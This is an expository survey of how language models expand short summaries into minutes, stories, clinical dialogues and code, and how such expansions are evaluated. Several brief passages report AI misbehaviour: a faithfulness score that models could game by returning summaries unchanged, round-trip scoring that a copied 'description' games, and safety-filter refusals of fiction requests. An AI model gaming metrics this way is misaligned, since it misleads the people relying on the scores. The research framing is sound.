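Most checks begin by splitting a text into separate claims. Models do this well on short factual answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated its source, 13 made no sense on their own, and the model had missed three others.

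It can be hard to make a claim understandable on its own without changing its meaning. A reader who sees only "The motion passed" can't tell which motion it was. "The motion to open the library at 10 passed" fixes this, but "The motion to open the library earlier passed" adds a guess about the old hours. *TriQua* (2026) tested tools for both faults and found that VeriScore's claims stood alone best but preserved the source's meaning less well.

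An entailment model can then check each claim. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For coverage, the expansion is the premise and a claim from the summary is the hypothesis. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Text Expansion*, used this order for a smaller task, adding descriptive phrases to single sentences. Coverage is then

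$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{summary claims that the expansion entails}}{\text{all summary claims}}.$$

Question answering can test coverage and contradiction together. *LongSumEval* (2026) checks summaries of long documents with questions, and has the model reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer. For an expansion, the questions should come from the summary and the answers from the expansion. Suppose a summary says a vote was 5-2, and the model uses the expanded minutes to answer "What was the vote?" An answer of "5-2" matches the summary, "4-3" contradicts it, and "UNANSWERABLE" shows a gap in coverage.

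Some questions should ask who did what. *When Less is More* (2026) cites the sentence "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin", which became "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny" after compression. Similarly, if the minutes say that Lund made the proposal and Ortiz objected, when it was the other way around, all the right names still appear. Entity recall, the measure from the deletion experiments, would therefore be perfect, but asking "Who objected?" would reveal the error.

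To check proportion, a tester can give the expansion to a model that hasn't seen *S*, ask for a summary of about 20 words, and compare its claims with those in *S*. A claim that appears only in *S* suggests that the expansion gave it too little emphasis. One that appears only in the new summary, like the fire, is probably too big an addition.

### Why summary measures run backwards

Many existing measures of faithfulness test whether a long source supports everything in a short summary of it. They can't be applied directly to summary expansion, where the input is the short text. If a tester enters the council summary as the source and the minutes as the output, the minutes will fail because they contain much that the summary's three sentences don't support.

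The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is typical. It tells a model to mark a summary sentence as unfaithful if it introduces anything the source doesn't contain, or if the model is in doubt. All five sentences of the first council expansion would fail, since each contains an invented detail, while a model that returned the summary unchanged would get full marks. *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) similarly warns that when researchers use these measures to judge simplified texts, models can score well by being overly conservative. Training a model on such a score would teach it to return stretched summaries.

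Swapping the texts fixes this. With the expansion as the source and the council summary as the output, the measure tests whether the summary is faithful to the expansion, and so whether the expansion covers what the summary says.

Another option is to change what counts as a fault. *EVAR* (2026) labels each claim in a model's output Support, Unknown or Contradict, depending on the evidence. It reports the share of claims that are contradicted separately from the share that are either contradicted or unknown. For an expansion, only the contradicted share should count against the model, so the town hall and the volunteers, which are unknown, would not be faults. The unknown share is still worth recording as a measure of how much the model made up.

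Costa-jussà and colleagues avoided the problem by not comparing expansions with their source. They score summaries partly on how well the source supports them, but their combined automatic score for expansions uses only repetition, grammar and the similarity of nearby sentences. None of these depends on the summary, so a fluent expansion of the wrong summary could score just as well. The combined score correlated at only 0.29 with human ratings of overall quality.

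### How reliable are the checks on long texts?

A person can check 100-word minutes against the summary in a minute or two. Longer texts usually need automatic checks, which are less dependable.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six measures of factual consistency on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. They had GPT-4o reword the summaries in seven ways that shouldn't affect their accuracy, such as replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one, and compared the scores before and after. No measure was consistently reliable, and equivalent negations caused problems even for the two most stable measures.

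The scores also depended on how much of the source text the researchers included. They compared each summary sentence with the most similar sentences in the source. Adding the two neighbouring sentences on each side raised one measure's average score from 0.36 to 0.64 for the same court judgments and summaries.

These results matter for coverage checks, which also search a long text for support for a short one. On the stories and judgments, the measures tended to give lower scores to broad claims, whose support is spread over many passages, and many claims in a summary are broad. However, Mujahid and colleagues had no human assessments to compare the scores with, so their results show how unstable the scores are but not how often they are wrong.

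Contradictions within a long text are also hard to find. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a checker that picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of each contradiction. On 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55% of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found far fewer errors (the paper gives both 14% and 17%), but they read all 200 stories in two days and were paid a dollar a story.

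A clean report is therefore weak evidence that a story has no errors. If a story has two errors and the checker has a 55% chance of catching each one independently, it will miss both about one time in five. Checking only neighbouring paragraphs would be worse, because related statements can be far apart. In stories that models wrote for the benchmark, contradictions about geography came, on average, almost a third of the story's length after the statement they contradicted.

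Checkers miss more contradictions as stories get longer. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a model judge look for contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words. For an early version of their story-writing system, the number of contradictions reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. It fell because the judge couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text, not because the stories were more consistent.

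They put a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and had the judge report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages came after the marker. The judge still used the whole story as evidence. This makes stories of different lengths comparable, but it doesn't count contradictions within the earlier chapters. Someone who wants to find every error could move this 10,000-word window through the whole story.

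Error counts from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same formula. The story-writing system DOME had about 1 error per 10,000 words in Li and colleagues' tests and between 7 and 10 in Wan and Chen's. The underlying models and test conditions differed, so the higher count doesn't show that DOME got worse.

### SemanticZip and the protected channel

In the *SemanticZip* pilot, Trukhina and Vashkelis measure how much survives when a model decodes a short message. They split the original into "atoms", small records with a subject, a predicate and a value, such as "rental car, allowed, false". If *A*<sub>c</sub> is the set of critical atoms in the original and *Â* is the set the decoder returns, their measures are

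$$\text{CAR} = \frac{|A_c \cap \hat{A}|}{|A_c|}, \qquad \text{WAR} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_c} w(a)\,\mathbf{1}[a \in \hat{A}]}{\sum_{a \in A_c} w(a)}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{|A_c \cap \hat{A}|}{|\hat{A}|}.$$

Critical Atom Recall (CAR) is the share of the original's critical atoms that reappear in the expansion. Weighted Atom Recall (WAR) gives each atom a weight *w* from 1 to 5, so losing an important one lowers the score more. Precision is the share of atoms in the expansion that match a critical atom in the original.

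Suppose the council summary has five critical atoms: the opening time and the vote, with weight 5 each; the date and Lund's objection, with weight 3 each; and the reason for the objection, with weight 2. Losing any one gives a CAR of 0.80. But losing the vote lowers WAR to 0.72, while losing the reason lowers it only to 0.89.

Trukhina and Vashkelis compared six formats, including two versions of their own notation, CCL:

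| Format | Tokens saved | CAR | WAR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prose | 19.1% | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.967 |
| CCL-Core | 8.7% | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.897 |
| JSON, a common data format | −3.4% | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.894 |
| CCL-Min | 39.4% | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Compact ASCII code | 46.5% | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.975 |
| Emoji code | 34.7% | 0.684 | 0.698 | 0.928 |

Carefully condensed prose preserved the most. The ASCII code (messages like "LIS/4d") saved nearly half the tokens and lost about a fifth of the weighted content. It also had the highest precision, meaning the decoder's mistakes were mostly omissions. But the decoder was instructed not to infer unsupported facts, so this doesn't show that a model asked for full minutes would add as little. Precision is also the wrong measure for that task, because the town hall and the volunteers would lower the score.

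The pilot is too small to rank the formats with confidence. Trukhina and Vashkelis wrote all five cases, the correct atoms, their weights and the compressed versions themselves, and they used a single decoder. The decoder returned a list of atoms, so the experiment doesn't show how many would survive in full prose.

The matching rule may be generous too. Two atoms match if their similarity is at least 0.72, with weights of 0.40 for the subject, 0.20 for the predicate, 0.10 for the type and 0.30 for the value. An atom that is right except for a completely wrong value scores 0.70 and just misses. If the scorer gives even slight credit for a close value, such as 1,300 euros instead of 1,200, the wrong figure counts as recovered. Trukhina and Vashkelis recommend trying other thresholds but didn't do so. At 0.65, one of the thresholds they suggest, an atom with a completely wrong value would match.

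Their protected channel reserves part of the message for exact numbers, negations and safety limits. The reason for it, which doesn't depend on these scores, is that a model's general expectations could overwrite a rare but critical detail. In the travel example, the channel records that the traveller wants no rental car, can spend at most 1,200 euros and has a severe peanut allergy, which most travellers don't have. The compact code carries the rest. Ordinary summaries don't have this protection. Wan and Chen point out that when a model keeps rewriting a summary of a story in progress, exact facts can change without anyone noticing.

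A protected list could also help catch the invented 4,000 euros, because a simple program can flag every figure, date and name in the expansion that isn't on the list. This would work even if the summariser dropped all figures. The program would also flag "twenty minutes" and "noon" in the first council expansion, and the trainee could then decide which to allow. Negations need a closer reading, because "Lund did not object" contains no new name or number.

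The list can only protect facts that somebody thought to put on it. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* notes that the person or program condensing a text doesn't know what later readers will ask.

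## How well do models expand summaries into documents and dialogues?

A model can expand the council summary into 100 words of minutes in a single pass. For a long report or a novel, developers usually have the model turn the short text into an outline first, then expand the outline one segment at a time.

### Writing one segment at a time

One reason for working in segments is that models used to stop long before the requested length. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked older models for stories in 100 sections, or about 20,000 words in total. Over five attempts, GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections and 959 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after 2 sections and 176 words. Newer models come much closer, but not every time. When Wan and Chen asked for a 10,000-word story in one call, 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts were within 20% of that length, compared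 with 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Summarize, Outline, and Elaborate*, wrote the segment method as a formula. They cut a text into segments *y*¹, *y*², and so on, and gave each segment *yⁱ* its own short summary *sⁱ*. The probability of a segment is then

$$p(\mathbf{y}^i \mid \mathbf{y}^{<i}, \mathbf{s}^i) = \prod_{l=1}^{n_i} p(y^i_l \mid y^i_{<l}, \mathbf{s}^i, \mathbf{y}^{<i}),$$

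where *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in the segment and *y*^{<i} stands for all the segments before it. Each new token depends on the segment's summary, on what the model has already written of that segment, and on the earlier segments.

The model needs both the summary and the earlier text. Suppose it has expanded the council's library debate and must now expand the debate about the swimming pool. The summary of the pool debate supplies the topic. But if the model had Lund leave at eight o'clock during the library debate, Lund can't speak about the pool at nine. The model invented Lund's departure, so it appears only in the earlier text and not in any summary.

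To choose between several candidate versions of a segment, Sun and colleagues add a backward check:

$$\mathbf{y}^i = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}^i}\left[\log p(\mathbf{y}^i \mid \mathbf{y}^{<i}, \mathbf{s}^i) + \log p(\mathbf{y}^{i-1} \mid \mathbf{y}^i)\right].$$

The second term measures how easily one could guess the previous segment from the new one, so it favours segments that clearly follow on from what came before. In practice, the model drafts a few candidates using the first term alone, then ranks them using both.

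This checks continuity, not agreement with the summary. A pool debate that kept referring back to the library could score well on the second term and still get the pool vote wrong. A tester who cared more about agreement could instead use log *p*(*sⁱ*|*yⁱ*), the log probability of the segment's summary given the segment. That measure would be similar to the proportion condition, but numerical.

Sun and colleagues' model could look back over at most 1,156 tokens of its own text. Current models can read whole novels, yet Wan and Chen's NSTAgent deliberately keeps earlier chapters out of the prompt. It works in four steps:

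1. A planner turns a story idea into an outline, with a title, description and target word count for every chapter. The outline doesn't change after that.
2. For each chapter, the model gets the original idea, the whole outline and a record of the story so far. The record holds each character's present situation, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and promises the story has yet to keep, such as an unexplained clue.
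3. The model can search or reread earlier chapters, then writes the new one. A program counts the words and sends the chapter back if it is too long or too short.
4. The model updates the record. It overwrites the characters' entries, adds new events and removes any promise that the chapter has kept.

The record solves the problem of Lund leaving early, since the outline couldn't have included a detail that didn't exist yet. Wan and Chen compared this system with a single call and with a running summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. For 10,000-word stories, their model judge gave these scores:

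| Model | Method | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Single call | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Running summary | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | NSTAgent | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Single call | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Running summary | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | NSTAgent | 6.8 | 9.3 |

The structured record clearly helped DeepSeek's model, but at this length GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well with a plain running summary. Wan and Chen report that NSTAgent's stories did not noticeably lose consistency or quality as they grew to 100,000 words.

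These stories began as short ideas, so the planner was free to invent the plot. Expanding a summary also requires the text to follow a plan, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) tested a book-writing system on 360 prompts and found that chapters followed their plans less and less as the book went on. In later chapters, a substantial part of the planned content no longer appeared reliably. Part of the early drop comes from the system's design, since it develops the first chapter's plan directly from the plan for the whole book but uses a further step for later chapters. When checking whether a long expansion covers its summary, it probably makes sense to start with the last chapters.

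A better outline doesn't guarantee a better text either. Song (2026) compared seven writing methods in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* and found that the ranking of their outlines only moderately matched the ranking of their finished texts. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, though.

 The same model wrote and judged everything, and the ranking of texts rests on six samples.

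### How people rated expansions in 2024

*LCFO*, which Costa-jussà and colleagues at Meta released in December 2024, was probably the first systematic test of summary expansion. They define the input as a standalone text that leaves out details and is 5%, 10% or 20% of the output's length.

The human evaluation used 102 television scripts, books, short stories and journal articles of about 5,000 words each. Professional writers had summarised each document at 20% of its length, and three models expanded every summary back to full length, producing 306 expansions. Three raters read each expansion alongside its summary and scored it on coverage of the main ideas, cohesion, detail, creativity, repetition and interest, then gave an overall mark out of 10.

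| Model | Expansion | Summary at 20% length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The right-hand column shows the same models' ratings for summarising documents. All three were rated lower for expanding summaries, but the ratings are only roughly comparable because different people rated the two tasks by different criteria and the summaries covered more kinds of document.

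The raters never saw the original documents, so the score of 6.4 doesn't measure how much of the originals the models recovered. No one asked professional writers to expand the same summaries, so it is hard to tell whether a person would score much higher.

Automatic scores agreed poorly with the human raters. HelloEval, which has a language model work through a checklist, was the better of the two overall scores, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.41. The other score, which does not use the summary, ranked GPT-4o mini last, although the raters clearly ranked it first.

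Costa-jussà and colleagues left news, politics, law and Wikipedia out of the expansion test. They considered fact-heavy subjects less suitable because a model might invent false facts, and their evaluation checked the output only against the summary. They did keep journal articles, which also contain many facts. The scores therefore mostly measure how well models expand stories and scripts, and don't measure how well they would expand real council minutes.

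### What has changed since then

The most obvious change is that newer models write much longer stories when asked. Li and colleagues gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and 422 of those prompts included a fairly complete plot outline to expand. Across all the prompts, GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929 and GPT-5 averaged 9,050.

Starting from an outline also seems to make stories more consistent. For most models, the checker found more contradictions when the prompt gave only a minimal plot than when it gave an outline, an opening, or a beginning and an end. The contradictions tended to appear near the middle of a story and in passages where the model's next-token predictions were less certain, so a tester with access to the model's probabilities could check those passages first.

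Li and colleagues' figures also show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 rarely refused this kind of request outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 1,998 of the 2,000 stories, so it refused at most 2 of the 422 expansions (0.5%). GPT-5 completed 1,990, so it refused at most 10 (2.4%). Li and colleagues attribute the missing stories to safety filters. However, these requests were for fiction, so there was little risk of misrepresenting a real document.

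Quality is harder to measure. In *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2025) had a model write synopses of chapters from popular Chinese web novels, then asked 24 other models to write the chapters from the synopses. DeepSeek-V3 scored the results and ranked them against scores for 4,000 human-written novels. The leading models, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored on par with top-tier web novels.

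The test behind that result favored the models in two ways. Their instructions listed the eight qualities that the judge would score, such as literary devices and sensory detail, while the novelists had no such list. The judge also didn't score agreement with the synopsis, so a model could have ignored the plot and still scored well.

Results from human readers are more mixed. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same detailed description of a passage to writers from leading American creative writing programmes and to three AI models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. When the models were given ordinary prompts, readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers preferred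 the AI's.

After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's passages. The researchers estimated that the trained readers would choose the AI's passage for writing quality 58% of the time and general readers 70%. The model could therefore write better than it had with prompting alone.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into passages in an author's style, which led them to reproduce copyrighted books word for word. The amount of information in a summary didn't predict how much of the book the models reproduced, which suggests that the text came from memory. A fine-tuned model's expansion may therefore read like the original because the model memorized parts of it.

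In January 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the web developer Laurie Voss's rule of thumb that a model will probably be great at turning a large amount of text into less and so-so at producing about the same amount, but if you want more text than you supplied, "forget about it". The LCFO scores, published a month earlier, were consistent with this. The rule has proved a poor forecast of length and readability, since models now write long stories from short outlines and many readers like the results. But it still holds for facts, because even a better model can't recover details missing from the summary, such as what Lund said.

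### What a summary of a conversation leaves out

A dialogue is harder to expand than a story in one respect, because a conversation has a shape that summaries routinely discard. Take this doctor's note:

> Dry cough for three days, no fever. Smokes ten cigarettes a day. Advised rest and fluids.

The note doesn't record the order of the conversation, and the patient may have mentioned smoking only while leaving. Clinical notes usually follow a fixed format, with the patient's account first, then the examination results, assessment and plan.

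The summary also omits who raised each topic. "No fever" is probably the answer to a question, since few patients list symptoms they don't have, but either the doctor or the patient could have brought up smoking. It leaves out hesitations too. The patient may have said "hardly at all" before saying "ten cigarettes a day". And "dry" may be the doctor's word for what the patient called a tickle.

A model that expands the note has to invent all of this, and it has to make two people sound different while doing so.

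### Planning, role-play and polishing

Researchers have worked on turning clinical notes into conversations mainly to get training data, because privacy law restricts the use of real consultations. The 2023 MEDIQA-Chat competition included a task in which systems wrote a conversation from a full clinical note. *UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that split the note into sections, wrote dialogue for each, and joined the results, much like the segment method for long documents. The team came second of the three whose scores the paper lists.

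The same team then developed it into *NoteChat* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which runs on GPT-3.5 and has three stages.

In the planning stage, a program picks out the medical terms in the note, and the model drafts a dialogue that uses them all. The system keeps only the order in which the terms appear in this draft and uses it as a checklist, so that symptoms come before test results and test results before treatment.

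In the role-play, one copy of the model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. Each of the doctor's questions has to use terms from the checklist, and the patient answers in everyday language. After each round, the program crosses off the terms that have come up, which steers the conversation towards an end.

Finally, the model polishes the whole dialogue twice, following ten rules drawn up with human experts. For example, technical terms should come from the doctor, while basic symptoms and medical history should come from the patient.

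Five medical practitioners generally preferred NoteChat's dialogues to GPT-4's. GPT-4 tended to copy sentences from the note. In one of its dialogues, the patient explained that an MRI scan in the neutral position had shown no significant stenosis (narrowing of the spinal canal). In NoteChat's dialogues, the doctor read such findings from the patient's records. However, GPT-4's prompt required it to include all the information in the note, which partly explains these problems.

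NoteChat's planning stage was essential. Without planning or the checklist, human judges preferred its dialogues to GPT-4's only 38% of the time. A checklist in random order raised this only to 40%, because the dialogues covered the material but jumped between topics. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred these disordered dialogues to its own 54% of the time. It seems to have given credit for the extra information without penalizing the disorder, which is a reason for caution about using model judges for this task.

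### Staying with the note and sounding like a conversation

NoteChat's prompts combine a demand for length with a ban on added information. The doctor may ask only questions whose answers are in the note, and the patient may not add information. Yet the dialogue should run to at least 30 or 40 turns and sound as colloquial as possible, with plenty of "hmm" and "okay" from the patient.

Real consultations include much that doctors leave out of their notes, such as small talk and questions about symptoms that the patient turns out not to have. If every question in a set of training dialogues gets a useful answer, a medical chatbot trained on them may never learn to ask questions that turn up nothing.

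A blanket ban on additions is therefore too strict, but with no ban, the model could invent symptoms such as chest pain. Following the proportion condition, the prompt could allow additions that a competent doctor would leave out when writing up the visit, such as a remark about parking, and forbid those the doctor would write down, such as a new symptom. Questions that the patient answers with "no" are harder to classify, because a patient's denial of chest pain is also a medical fact. For those, the prompt could list symptoms that the patient doesn't have.

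Wang and colleagues measured how much wording a dialogue shares with its note using ROUGE-1, which counts matching words and runs from 0 to 100. GPT-4's dialogues scored 52.7, NoteChat's scored 37.2, and dialogues people wrote for the same notes scored 35.3. The dialogues that stayed closer to the note were therefore less like human ones.

Das, Albassam and Sun (2024), in *Synthetic Patient-Physician Dialogue Generation from Clinical Notes Using LLM*, went the other way. Their system, SynDial, has GPT-3.5 write a dialogue and then scores it as

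$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{extractiveness} + \alpha\cdot\text{similarity}.$$

Extractiveness is the generated dialogue's word overlap with the note, and similarity is its word overlap with a human-written dialogue. If the score falls below a threshold, the model is given the note and the score and generates another dialogue. After three rounds, the system keeps the best attempt. When no human-written dialogue exists, which is the usual reason for wanting a synthetic one, α has to be 0, so only overlap with the note counts.

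Das and colleagues compared the systems on a test set of 20 notes. Their factuality score is the share of the note's medical concepts that reappear in the dialogue:

| System | Similarity | Extractiveness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NoteChat | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| SynDial | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

SynDial came first on factuality and extractiveness, which compare a dialogue with its note, and last on the measure that compares it with human conversation. Das and colleagues argue that the first two matter more. That is reasonable for factuality, since a dialogue that omits half the symptoms is a poor match for its note. But high extractiveness doesn't seem like a virtue when human dialogues score about 0.35. The factuality score also measures only coverage, so it doesn't penalise invented symptoms.

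### Do models learn from these dialogues?

Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest using expansions in a kind of back-translation. One model expands a real summary into a synthetic document, and a second model learns to produce the summary from that document. The second model's training targets are therefore real text, and the invented detail appears only in its inputs.

Some invented details can still do harm. If a synthetic consultation includes chest pain that the real note doesn't mention, the second model learns that notes can leave out chest pain. An expansion that breaks the proportion condition is therefore bad training data, even if it covers everything in the summary.

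Wang and colleagues tested training in both directions with a small Llama 2 model. These are the ROUGE-1 scores against human-written texts:

| Training data | Dialogue from note | Note from dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 22.1 |
| NoteChat only | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| Human-written only | 31.1 | 38.4 |
| Both | 42.5 | 43.8 |

Models trained on NoteChat's data scored higher at writing dialogues than models trained on human-written data, perhaps because there was much more of it. For writing notes, NoteChat's data was almost useless alone, but adding it to the human-written data raised the score by more than 5 points. This is possibly because NoteChat's dialogues come from case reports in medical journals, which don't look much like ordinary clinical notes, so the model still needed human examples to learn the format. Case reports also favour rare conditions, and Wang and colleagues warn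 that a chatbot trained on them might overtreat patients with common ones.

Das and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. When they added SynDial's dialogues to 1,200 human-written training examples, the score for writing notes rose from 0.325 to 0.333. This increase could easily be due to chance, because there were 20 test notes and one training run for each condition.

Neither note-writing test shows whether the method of expansion matters, because neither compares the new dialogues with an equal number generated from a simple prompt. Stolte and Fetzer made that comparison with German consultations, and the model trained on the more varied dialogues was more accurate.

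## What changes when the text to be regenerated is code?

Code is easier to check than dialogue or minutes, because anyone can run it and see what it does. Two programs can also differ in nearly every line and still do the same thing. This function gives the result of a council vote:

```python
def result(yes, no):
    if yes > no:
        return "passed"
    return "failed"
```

So does this one, though only the first line is the same:

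```python
def result(yes, no):
    margin = yes - no
    return "failed" if margin <= 0 else "passed"
```

Someone who had lost the first function could use the second in its place. The objection "I cannot know the original" is therefore weaker for code than for minutes, where people want to know what Lund actually said. A programmer usually wants the behaviour back, and tests can check much of it. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.

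### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this idea into a measure. A model describes a piece of code in words, then writes new code from the description and the lines around the gap. The project's own tests decide whether the new code is good enough. The round-trip check for prose compares two summaries, whereas this one compares two programs:

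$$\text{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\right]\right].$$

For code, *x* is the original code, *M* writes a description *y* of it, and *M*⁻¹ writes new code *x̂* from the description. The similarity is 1 if the new code passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, Allamanis and colleagues sample three descriptions and generate one new version of the code from each.

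Suppose that the tests for the council function check only that a 5-2 vote gives "passed" and a 2-5 vote gives "failed". The model writes three descriptions:

- Return "passed" if yes votes outnumber no votes, and "failed" otherwise.
- Report whether the motion passed.
- Return "failed" if no votes outnumber yes votes, and "passed" otherwise.

The first reproduces the original behaviour. The second could easily produce a function that returns True or False, which fails both tests. The third produces a function that passes both tests but treats a tie as a win, a mistake that a test with a 3-3 vote would have caught. The score is 2/3 because two of the three versions pass, but only one is correct.

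One real example is a function that skips items it has seen recently. Gemini Pro described it three times. The first description left out a condition, and the third was wrong. The second was ambiguous, and the code regenerated from it removed an item that the original had only looked at. This didn't change the function's behaviour, so only the second description passed, and the score was 1/3.

Model-written descriptions lost a lot of information in these tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the best model solved 75.6% of the problems from the benchmark's own descriptions and 40.2% from descriptions it had written itself. The comparison is a little unfair, because the benchmark's descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, and the researchers limited the model's descriptions to 128 characters.

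A model can also succeed without using the description, since a function name like `is_palindrome` may reveal enough on its own. To measure how much the description helps, Allamanis and colleagues also tested models with the description replaced by "TODO: Implement." Across 58 open-source projects, Gemini Pro scored 21.5 percentage points higher with the real descriptions than with the placeholder.

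### What tests miss

Tests often run a line of code without checking what it does. Allamanis and colleagues picked passages that the projects' tests ran and found that about 40% could be deleted without changing any test result. They excluded those passages because any replacement would have passed.

A "description" that copies the code word for word gets a perfect score for round-trip correctness, so anyone who trains a model on this measure needs some way to limit copying.

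Under stricter tests, most rebuilt functions differ from the original. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 Python functions and rebuild each one ten times. They added tests until these ran about 90% or more of each function, and they counted a change in any tested value as a difference. Only 2% of the versions rebuilt from precise descriptions matched the original on every value tested, compared with 0.25% of those rebuilt from broad descriptions. Roughly 30% crashed, and nearly all the rest ran but behaved differently. Current models would probably do better, since GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and it may not have known how each function fitted into its project.

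One of their examples shows how small the missing detail can be. The original function turns text into a Python comment by adding "#" and a space, but omits the space when the text starts with certain punctuation marks. The description didn't list the marks, so the model guessed a different set. Given `!/bin/sh`, the original returns `#!/bin/sh`, while the rebuilt version returns `# !/bin/sh`. Unix scripts use the first form on their first line to name the program that should run them, and the extra space stops that line from working.

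Hamidi and colleagues produced these faulty versions on purpose. If a project's tests give the same results for a faulty version and the original, the project needs another test.

### Eleven files rebuilt from descriptions

Arman and Molybog moved from functions to whole files. They ran eleven files from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, through the round trip three times each with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured fidelity, the share of the original tests that the new file passes, and density, the number of tokens in the description divided by the number in the code.

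| File | Lines | Density | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| unitsystem_v2 | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| homomorphisms | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| lambdify | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| symbol | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| pycode | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| gamma_matrices | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

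Mean fidelity was 0.32, and the correlation between density and fidelity was 0.88. The model rebuilt only one file perfectly every time, and that file's description was 57% longer than its code, so keeping the code would have taken less space. A long description didn't guarantee accurate reconstruction. The two unitsystem files also had descriptions longer than their code but scored only about 0.6.

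File size could explain part of the correlation, because longer files got sparser descriptions (the correlation between lines and density is −0.77) and tended to score lower (−0.54). But the correlation between density and fidelity is still about 0.85 after controlling for the number of lines, so size doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Eleven files from one project aren't enough to be sure, especially since two appear to be versions of the same file.

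A file's score also depends on how much of the project imports it. Much of SymPy imports its core files, so a syntax error or a wrong name in one of them can stop every test from running, and this was the main cause of the zeros. A zero may therefore reflect one bad line in the new file rather than a useless description. Files that little else depends on could earn partial credit.

A simpler experiment separated completeness from length. Arman and Molybog asked a model for five configuration settings that it could learn only from a description. The model returned as many settings as the description contained, whether one, three or five. A 38-word description and a 664-word one with the same facts worked equally well. In a harder version, a long description explained each setting in words but never gave its exact name, and the model got nothing right. Adding the names fixed this, even when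 they were surrounded by filler. Denser descriptions probably help because they leave less out.

The researchers then had a second model improve the instructions for writing descriptions. After each attempt, it received the scores and rewrote the instructions. There was a small penalty for length, so 300 extra words lowered the score as much as a 0.1 drop in fidelity. The final instructions require every import, the literal value of every constant, exact signatures and defaults, and the conditions for each error and return value. On two files not used for tuning, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0, and the descriptions got shorter. Two files are a very small sample, but the new instructions address the same omissions that the researchers had found by hand.

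### When a description can replace the source

Arman and Molybog originally aimed to help coding agents fix bugs. They first removed the file with the bug and asked an agent to write a complete, corrected version. With only the bug report, the agent's version passed an average of 8% of the tests. A description written with the original instructions raised this to 21%, and one written with the improved instructions raised it to 71%. Three files that had scored zero in the round trip (symbol, pycode and gamma_matrices) now scored between 95% and 100%, so their size hadn't been the obstacle. Rings and lambdify stayed at about 10%.

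The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source. On 58 tasks, an agent fixed 33 bugs with the bug report alone and 29 when it also had a description of about 80 words, a difference that could be due to chance. Full-length descriptions seemed to do harm in a smaller test, where the agent fixed 4 of 15 bugs with them and 9 without. Arman and Molybog think a complete description leads the agent to rewrite a file that needs only a small repair.

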